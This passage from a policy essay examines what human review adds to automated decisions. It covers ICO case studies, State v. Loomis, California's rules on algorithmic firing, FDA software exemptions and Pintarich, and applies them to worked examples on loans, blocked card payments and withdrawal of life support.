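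One of the ICO's case studies is almost an equal-information experiment. A tool asks candidates questions and rates them red, amber or green. The manager can see each rating and every answer, and her training tells her to review them all. She reads the green candidates' answers and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the reds before rejecting them. According to the ICO, these rejections are solely automated decisions, even though she clicked the button and could see the same answers as the tool.

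The legal status of a decision can therefore change from one candidate to the next. If the tool rates 350 of 500 applicants red and reviewing each file properly takes four minutes, reviewing them all would take more than 23 hours. The tool saves the employer money mainly by making those hours unnecessary, so the manager has most reason to skip the files of the candidates whose rejections need a human check.

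The ICO contrasts her with a recruiter whose involvement is meaningful because he weighs every candidate's score and answers and also looks at their CVs. The CVs may give him information that the tool lacked, but extra information isn't part of the ICO's test, so a recruiter who weighed only the answers would probably pass too. Designing the tool or setting its weights doesn't count as human involvement in the decision, because that work is finished before anyone applies.

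The ICO lets employers choose between properly involving a person in every candidate's case and automating the decisions with the required safeguards. They can't automate the rejections and call the result human. The UK rule therefore serves more to penalize token human approval than to require human approval. Philosophers have argued for something stronger, a right to a human decision.

### A judge's own reasons

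The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22, so courts, legislatures and agencies deal with one kind of decision at a time. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence before the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Before sentencing him, the judge had seen a report that rated him high risk, produced by COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company kept its method secret, and Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process.

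The court upheld the sentence. The sentencing judge had stated that the score only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. The court held that judges may consider such a score but may not let it determine the sentence, and that they must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. It also required reports to warn judges about the tool's limits, including that it identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.

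Whether the recommendation changed the decision is the right question, but a judge is poorly placed to answer it, because people don't reliably know what influenced them and nobody can rerun a sentencing hearing. The Dane County trial, also in Wisconsin, shows that a court can answer it for a large group of cases by comparing decisions made with and without the recommendation.

Corroboration is also doubtful when the judge and the tool share evidence. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. A judge who reads the same record and then takes a high score as confirmation is partly counting the record twice. *Loomis* does not prevent this, because the judge can satisfy the rule by citing the criminal record as an independent factor even though the tool has already used it. Written reasons are still useful because they give the defendant something to challenge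 on appeal.

### Corroborating the machine in California

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, which covers lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Technology substantially replaces a person if a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

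A lender whose officers meet this standard has no duty under these rules to notify applicants about the model or let them opt out. Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, which would have included much advisory AI. Under the final version, a careful officer meets the standard by reading the score together with a file that contains all the relevant information, and the lender doesn't have to show that her review ever changes a decision.

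The state's new restriction on firing by algorithm deals with information more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

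The "or" means that a reviewer can comply by looking only at what the system saw. An earlier, stricter version of the bill required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. At least one summary describes the final law as if it kept that idea. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reported that a manager must back up the system's output with other evidence, such as performance reviews.

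Suppose a warehouse's system recommends firing a worker for arriving late 14 times, based on his badge swipes. A reviewer with the same badge records can notice that the system treated three public holidays as missed shifts. She can't see that the badge reader at the side door was broken for a week, or that his supervisor had agreed to a later start. An interview would reveal both. The final law therefore protects workers when a system misreads its data, but not reliably when the data are wrong. Allegheny County's hotline workers caught the second kind of error by checking other sources.

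The reviewer's duty to reject "incomplete" output is weaker for the same reason. Someone who has only the system's data often cannot tell that anything is missing. A cautious employer will let reviewers interview the worker, as the law allows, and the interview will help more than the reviewer's signature.

Much will also depend on the word "primarily", which the law doesn't define. An employer that says it gave the system's output little weight doesn't have to corroborate the output or give the worker written notice that a human reviewed the decision. But if a plaintiff shows in court that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small compared with the cost of careful review at a large firm, though a plaintiff may also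 be able to claim damages.

The law also forbids employers to use an automated system to break employment or civil rights law, to infer characteristics that discrimination law protects, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. But its rule on human review covers only discipline and dismissal. A bill with the same nickname, "No Robo Bosses", would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. A Californian job applicant whom a tool rates red therefore has to rely on the privacy rules and general employment law.

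### Whether the clinician can follow the reasoning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but since 2016 federal law has exempted some software that advises clinicians. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. In its guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe, in plain language, the method behind the recommendations and the evidence for that method, and point out relevant information missing from the patient's record.

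Having the same facts about the patient is not enough to meet this condition, because a doctor may have the complete record and still not know why the software recommends one drug over another. If she can't examine the reasons, the software needs to satisfy the FDA; otherwise, the law leaves the checking to her. Of the rules compared here, this one depends most directly on what the person can know.

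Software for urgent decisions usually fails the condition, because a clinician in an emergency has no time to review anything. Congress set a separate condition that excludes software that analyses medical images, however clear its explanations are, even though a radiologist sees the same X-ray as the AI.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also said that software giving a single recommendation instead of a list of options fell outside the exemption. The 2026 revision relaxed this, and the agency now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. That makes sense when there is only one reasonable treatment, but the software's developer decides when that is the case, and a doctor who sees one option may not think of the others.

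The larger weakness is that the condition concerns what a clinician could do, so software that meets it remains exempt even if doctors accept every recommendation without opening the explanation. The FDA's exemption doesn't distinguish between careful and careless clinicians, and malpractice law has to deal with the difference. Explanations also don't reliably lead to better decisions, as the earlier experiment with 1,626 users showed.

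### A letter that nobody decided

Under most of these rules, an organisation that automates takes on extra duties. In one Australian case, however, the tax office avoided being held to a commitment because a computer had produced it. In 2014 the office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich and told him that a payment of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. An officer had produced the letter by entering figures into a computer template. Pintarich borrowed money and paid, but the tax office later said it had never agreed to waive the rest of the interest.

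In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an expression, but nobody had gone through the process of deciding to waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must change as governments automate more of their work, and that letting an agency disown a letter that every reader would take to be its decision would undermine basic principles of administrative law.

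The majority's test depends on whether anybody thought about the question. If a careful officer reads a file and agrees with the model, her letter is a decision because she has reached a conclusion, even though she had no information of her own. The careless officer's signature expresses a conclusion she never reached, so a court that followed the majority strictly might find that she had decided nothing.

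Under European law, her carelessness would give the applicant extra rights, because the refusal would be an automated decision. Under *Pintarich*, applicants could lose rights because of such carelessness, since someone who received a favourable letter couldn't hold the agency to it, and someone who was refused might struggle to show that there was a decision for a court to review.

The ruling has limits because it concerned an officer's mistake with a template, and no statute had authorised a computer to waive the interest. Australian social security law, by contrast, authorises computers to make decisions and treats those made under the department's control as decisions of the department's head. People can appeal against them as they would against any other decision, even if no official read the file.

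## What follows for governance: what a human signature should be required to add

Most laws on automated decisions depend on whether a person was really involved, but few specify what that person should contribute. A government writing a new rule has four main options. It could require a person to authorise every decision. It could treat advice that people nearly always follow as an automated decision. It could make organisations prove that the human's role works before using a system. Or it could let the system decide and have people audit samples and hear appeals.

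### Requiring a signature

One argument for mandatory signatures is based on what institutions owe the people they judge. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, courts and agencies should let people plead their case to someone who can feel what a prison stay or the loss of benefits would mean. The review cites the US Supreme Court's rule in *Morgan v. United States* that the one who hears must be the one who decides. But a loan officer who reads a file and signs a letter hasn't heard the applicant. The rule supports letting the applicant talk to someone who can change the result, which could happen after an automatic refusal.

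Another reason, given in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), is that people can understand and respond to situations in ways that nobody can write into a system. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, similarly point out that a human can bend a rule when following it would be wrong, and that a driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer around one. The human keeps this advantage even with equal information, since the driver and the car's software have the same view of the animal.

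Reviewers may not use this freedom well. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. Those who received AI recommendations were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An officer is therefore unlikely to add values that the model lacks unless her employer wants her to.

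*Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) adds that a person who will suffer for a mistake has a reason to prevent it, and that nobody has yet found a way to punish an algorithm. Regulators can punish a lender, though, so the incentive doesn't have to fall on the officer.

Mandatory signatures take up officers' time, and they can also make a bad system look safe. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. He concluded that they are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, which most of the evidence contradicts. Green argues that human oversight lets an agency take credit when an algorithm works and blame its staff when it fails. In one of his examples, Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief had admitted that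 the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators.

A stricter policy would require the officer to make the decision herself. *Metis AI* (2026) calls it a category error to have people review an AI's output in tasks where legitimacy matters, because answering for a decision is part of making it. On this view, the officer should reach and explain her own decision, using the model only for analysis. The applicant would then get a real human decision. But the lender would save little time, and the decision would often be less accurate if the model reads files better than she does.

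### Counting followed advice as automated

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool, according to the EDPS. Where staff rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants a presumption of automation, meaning the organisation should oversee the system as if it were deciding alone. A legislature could go further and attach the duties that often come with automated decisions, such as testing, notice and a right of appeal.

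This would remove the incentive to add a token human. Twenty of the 41 documents that Green surveyed restrict only "solely" automated decisions, so an organisation may be able to avoid those restrictions by adding someone who does nothing.

It is hard to decide how much agreement is too much. Suppose a law presumed that decisions were automated whenever people followed at least 95% of recommendations, and a lender's model was right about 980 of every 1,000 applicants. An officer would have to override it at least 51 times per 1,000 applicants to avoid the presumption, and at least 31 of those overrides would replace a right decision with a wrong one.

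A better law would let the lender rebut the presumption with evidence that its officers catch errors. It should also keep the consequences of the presumption moderate, such as requiring testing, notice and appeal. These safeguards would help applicants even when their officer is careful, so a lender that couldn't prove its officers' worth would only have to provide protections that applicants should probably have anyway. Some lenders would then decide that they couldn't afford both officers and safeguards and would dismiss the officers, which would be a loss only if the officers were adding something.

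### Making organisations justify the human's role

Green proposes replacing this kind of oversight with "institutional oversight." Before a government agency uses an algorithm, it would have to publish a report with evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human role works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

Some uses would be forbidden however well a person supervised them. Green's examples include predictive policing and police use of facial recognition. For other uses, whether to allow them would depend on how far the agency can trust the algorithm and how much discretion the decision needs. A decision needs discretion when someone has to balance vague or conflicting aims in cases that are hard to classify in advance.

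| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit |

Predicting whether a borrower will default requires little discretion, so Green's scheme would let a well-tested model make a public lender's decisions almost alone. He warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. Deciding whether to forgive a struggling family's debt belongs in the right-hand column.

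Before an agency has people work with an algorithm, Green wants it to test the combination. The agency would start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then test the professionals who will do the job. After adoption, it would keep monitoring overrides, for example for racial disparities. None of the policies he surveyed required such tests before use.

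In the two mixed cells of the table, Green would keep people deciding alone until research showed that the algorithm helped them. This default is weak because it requires no evidence that the people decide well. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than an algorithm, and Green's default could leave them in charge without any test. Agencies should have to produce the same kind of evidence for the arrangement they already have.

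Public approval has drawbacks too. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A council can sensibly debate whether a city should use an algorithm for a certain purpose, but few councillors could judge an experiment on reviewers. Private lenders have no electorate, so a regulator would have to take the council's place.

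Green's tests also depend on someone having defined the human's role. Crootof and colleagues argue that policymakers often add a person carelessly, expecting to combine the strengths of people and machines. The result can combine human slowness with machine inflexibility. They want policymakers to choose the human's role and then regulate the whole system around it. *Humans in the Loop* distinguishes nine roles, including correcting mistakes, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected and being accountable.

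These roles need different people in different places. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to be able to stop the system but doesn't have to sign anything on an ordinary day. Someone who gives reasons has to be available to the applicant afterwards.

### Letting the system decide, then checking

Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 applicants a year and can pay for 333 hours of review. It can have an officer spend one minute on every refusal, or let the model decide and have an auditor spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000 refusals chosen at random. The auditor has time to check bank statements and call people, so she can find information the model didn't have.

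Audits are good at finding common faults but often don't protect the individuals affected. If a fault affects one refusal in 100, about 10 of the 1,000 sampled files will have it, so the audit will almost certainly find it. But the fault will have harmed about 200 people, and the other 190 will benefit only if the lender searches its records for them. If a fault affects just two people, the audit has only about a one in ten chance of including either of them.

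The EDPS raises the same objections. Auditors find the harm after it has happened, and people outside the sample may never get a remedy. The EDPS recommends sampling across different groups, checking more cases when the risk is high or the system is unsure, using the results to correct the system, and being open about the method. If auditors decide some of the sampled cases from scratch, this also provides the random human discretion that can draw information out of applicants.

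Appeals can reveal errors that no auditor would see in the file, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. But they put the burden on people already harmed by the decision, and Green points out that many of them lack the means or the knowledge to appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* adds that European law gives people a right to human intervention without guidance on how to judge the quality of that intervention.

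A lender could reduce both problems. Its refusal letters could list the debts and income that the model used, so that applicants could spot mistakes. The person who hears the appeal should be able to obtain new documents and reverse the decision. The lender could also phone a random sample of 200 refused applicants who didn't appeal. If 10 of them had good grounds for appeal, roughly 5% of all those who didn't appeal probably did too. The lender could compare that estimate with the number of successful appeals to see how well the appeal system worked.

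### How much the person can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human roles using the oracle machine from computer science, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the human is the outside source. The paper counts a question as real only if different answers could lead to different results, and merely stopping the program doesn't count as a different result.

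| Arrangement | Real questions | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The model proposes one loan, and the officer can release it or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The model offers several loans, and the officer chooses |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The officer and the model work out the loan together, question by question |

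An officer who can only sign or refuse is therefore a monitor, even if she is very careful. Chiodo and colleagues think the law should require at least endpoint action for important decisions, and ideally involved interaction. This fits the bargaining models, in which a person with only a veto may have to accept a proposal far from what she wants.

The classification measures what the officer could change, not what she adds. Chiodo and colleagues note that a designer could ask the human "What is 1+1?" and make the result depend on her answer, even though the machine could have answered the question itself. Similarly, an officer with the same file, the same aims and no better judgement than the model adds nothing it couldn't supply, however many questions it asks her. She could also make the result worse, as did the participants who edited the estimates of students' maths results.

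Another drawback of involving the officer is that, after a long exchange, nobody may be able to tell whether she or the model caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable. An organisation should therefore decide on the human's role first, then give her as much influence as that role needs.

### A procedure for assigning the human's role

Before using a system, an organisation can write down what it expects a person to add, which might be facts, an independent check, values, or responsibility for the decision.

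| What the person should add | What she needs | How to test it | Arrangement if the test succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | A source that the system lacks | Compare outcomes with and without the source | She contributes before the decision, or on appeal if the harm is reversible |
| An independent check | Original records, time and a view of her own | Planted errors and the outcomes of overrides | A signature if errors are costly, and random audits otherwise |
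| Values | Other options to choose from, and permission to depart from the score | See whether different people depart from it in the same cases | A signature only if nobody can write the values down |
| Someone to answer for the decision | Power to change or stop the system | Check whether she can explain a decision and put it right | Usually a named manager, without a signature on each case |

A lender that expects a loan officer to add facts the model lacks has to give her the bank statements or let her call the applicant. If the statements help, the lender should ask whether the model could read them too, in which case her role may be temporary.

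Planted errors are the best test of whether a reviewer checks independently. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A lender could alter a copy of a file, add a wrong recommendation and hold back any letter that resulted. If it planted one error in every 100 files, an officer who reviews 5,000 files a year would get 50 of them. If she caught 40, her true detection rate would probably be between 67% and 89%.

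The lender should also count how often she overturns sound recommendations, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. These two rates, together with the cost of errors and of her time, show whether review pays. Some planted errors should be visible in the model's inputs and others only in the original records, so that the lender learns which kind she can catch. But the lender can plant only errors that someone has thought of, so the test may underrate someone like Petrov. It may also overrate an officer who has learned what planted errors look like.

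The outcomes of her overrides show whether her disagreements with the model help. To get outcomes for her refusals too, the lender could follow the model in a random tenth of the cases where she would refuse someone it approves. If there are 400 such cases a year, 40 applicants would get a loan. If 28 of them repaid, the true repayment rate could be from about 55% to 82%. That range includes the earlier break-even rate of 75%, so the lender still couldn't tell whether her refusals helped. It would need several hundred loans to find out.

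Time per case is useful mainly for detecting reviews that are too short. If a file takes four minutes to read and officers average 30 seconds, they can't be checking it independently. A long average proves much less, because an officer may leave a file open without reading it. The lender learns more by recording which documents each officer opened and what the officer decided before seeing the score.

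To test values, the lender could give two officers the same 1,000 files and have them work separately. If each departs from the score on 100 files for unrelated reasons, they will both depart from it on the same 10 or so files. If they both do so on 60, they are responding to something they share. It might be a purpose the model misses or a shared prejudice, so somebody has to read the 60 files. If the reason is good and easy to state, the lender can change the model. The signature is worth keeping for cases where the reason is good but nobody manages to turn it into a rule.

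A person who is accountable for decisions needs power over the system more than the authority to sign them off. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece on US agencies, argues that somebody must be able to suspend a system and accept responsibility when it fails. That person will usually be the manager who sets the cut-off and the officers' workload.

Liability should follow the same power. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the system warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, yet she alone faced criminal liability. She had allegedly been watching her phone, but Uber had designed both the car and her job. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could borrow from a 2006 British ruling on workers exposed to asbestos by several employers. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the cancer, so the court made each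 employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there.

Influence over a loan is harder to measure than years of exposure. Parliament also soon changed the asbestos rule so that victims could claim the full amount from any one employer. A similar rule would suit loans. The applicant could claim the full amount from the lender, which could then recover a share from the company that supplied the model. The officer would pay nothing unless she had been seriously negligent or malicious.

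All this depends on records. In a discussion on a European Commission forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, participants suggested recording what the reviewer saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation and with what confidence, and whether the reviewer could still intervene. One participant pointed out that nobody can reconstruct what was on the reviewer's screen six months later if the system didn't save it at the time.

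If a reviewer's role fails its test, the organisation should change or remove it. The organisation could give the reviewer better records or more time and test her again. If she still adds nothing, a reliable system can decide alone, with audits and appeals, but her signature does not justify using an unreliable one.

### Blocked card payments

Suppose a bank's fraud model blocks 10,000 card payments a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour days without a break. The reviewers would mostly see the same payment history as the model, and customers would be waiting at the till.

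The cardholder knows whether she made the payment, which is the missing fact. The bank can let the model block the payment, then message her at once and release it when she confirms it. This is a quick appeal with new information. It doesn't work if a thief has both her phone and her card, so the bank should ask for stronger proof before releasing a large payment.

A human signature on each blocked payment would add very little. Instead, auditors could examine 100 blocked payments a day, half chosen at random and half from cases where the model had low confidence or the customer didn't reply. They should phone some of those customers and check a sample of the payments the model let through. A named manager should have to suspend the model if wrongful blocks rise above a limit the bank set beforehand.

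The bank should pay for the harm that a wrongful block causes, since it chose the model and the cut-off. It should also consider how easily each decision can be reversed. A customer can repeat a blocked supermarket payment five minutes later, but closing her account could leave her unable to pay her rent. A person at the bank should review each closure before it takes effect, using the customer's explanation as well as the model's score.

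### Withdrawing life support

Suppose an intensive-care system estimates that an unconscious patient has a 1% chance of recovery and recommends withdrawing life support. The doctors have the same scans and test results as the system. Nobody can undo a mistaken withdrawal, so an appeal or a later audit can't help the patient.

The case for authorisation is much stronger here, even if the doctors predict no better than the system. The chance of recovery doesn't show what the patient would have wanted, but her family may know. Even if the hospital gave the system a record of her wishes, someone would still have to talk to the family and judge whether a 1% chance would have been enough for her. Under Green's scheme, the decision needs a great deal of discretion, so the system could at most assist the doctors.

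The doctors can also check the prediction. The EDPS recommends that a second person review critical decisions, and describes a version in which two people judge at the same time without knowing each other's view. Two doctors could each examine the patient and record a prognosis before seeing the system's estimate or the other doctor's. Their agreement is stronger evidence if one of them can repeat a test, because a mislabelled scan would mislead everyone who relied on it.

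Even weak reviewers can be worth having when one kind of error is this much worse than the other. Suppose the system is wrong in 1 of every 100 such recommendations, and the doctors catch 30% of the wrong ones but also overrule 5% of the sound ones. Over 100 patients, they prevent 0.3 wrongful deaths and prolong treatment without benefit for about 5 people. Their review does more good than harm if a wrongful death is more than about 17 times as bad as prolonging one patient's treatment. Most people would think it is, although the extra days can be hard on the patient and her family.

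The hospital can't test the doctors the way the bank tests its model. If they withdraw treatment, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the prediction was right, so records of past cases can make the system look more accurate than it is. The hospital can't plant errors in the care of current patients, but it can take old cases in which treatment continued and the outcome is known, alter some of the recommendations, and see whether doctors notice. Those patients may differ from the ones whose treatment ended, so a good score would be only partial reassurance.

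Treatment should also continue by default unless two doctors authorise its withdrawal, so that no patient dies because of a busy weekend or a missed message. The doctors should answer for their examination and for how they established the patient's wishes. The hospital and the system's maker should answer for a faulty prediction that no careful doctor could have detected.
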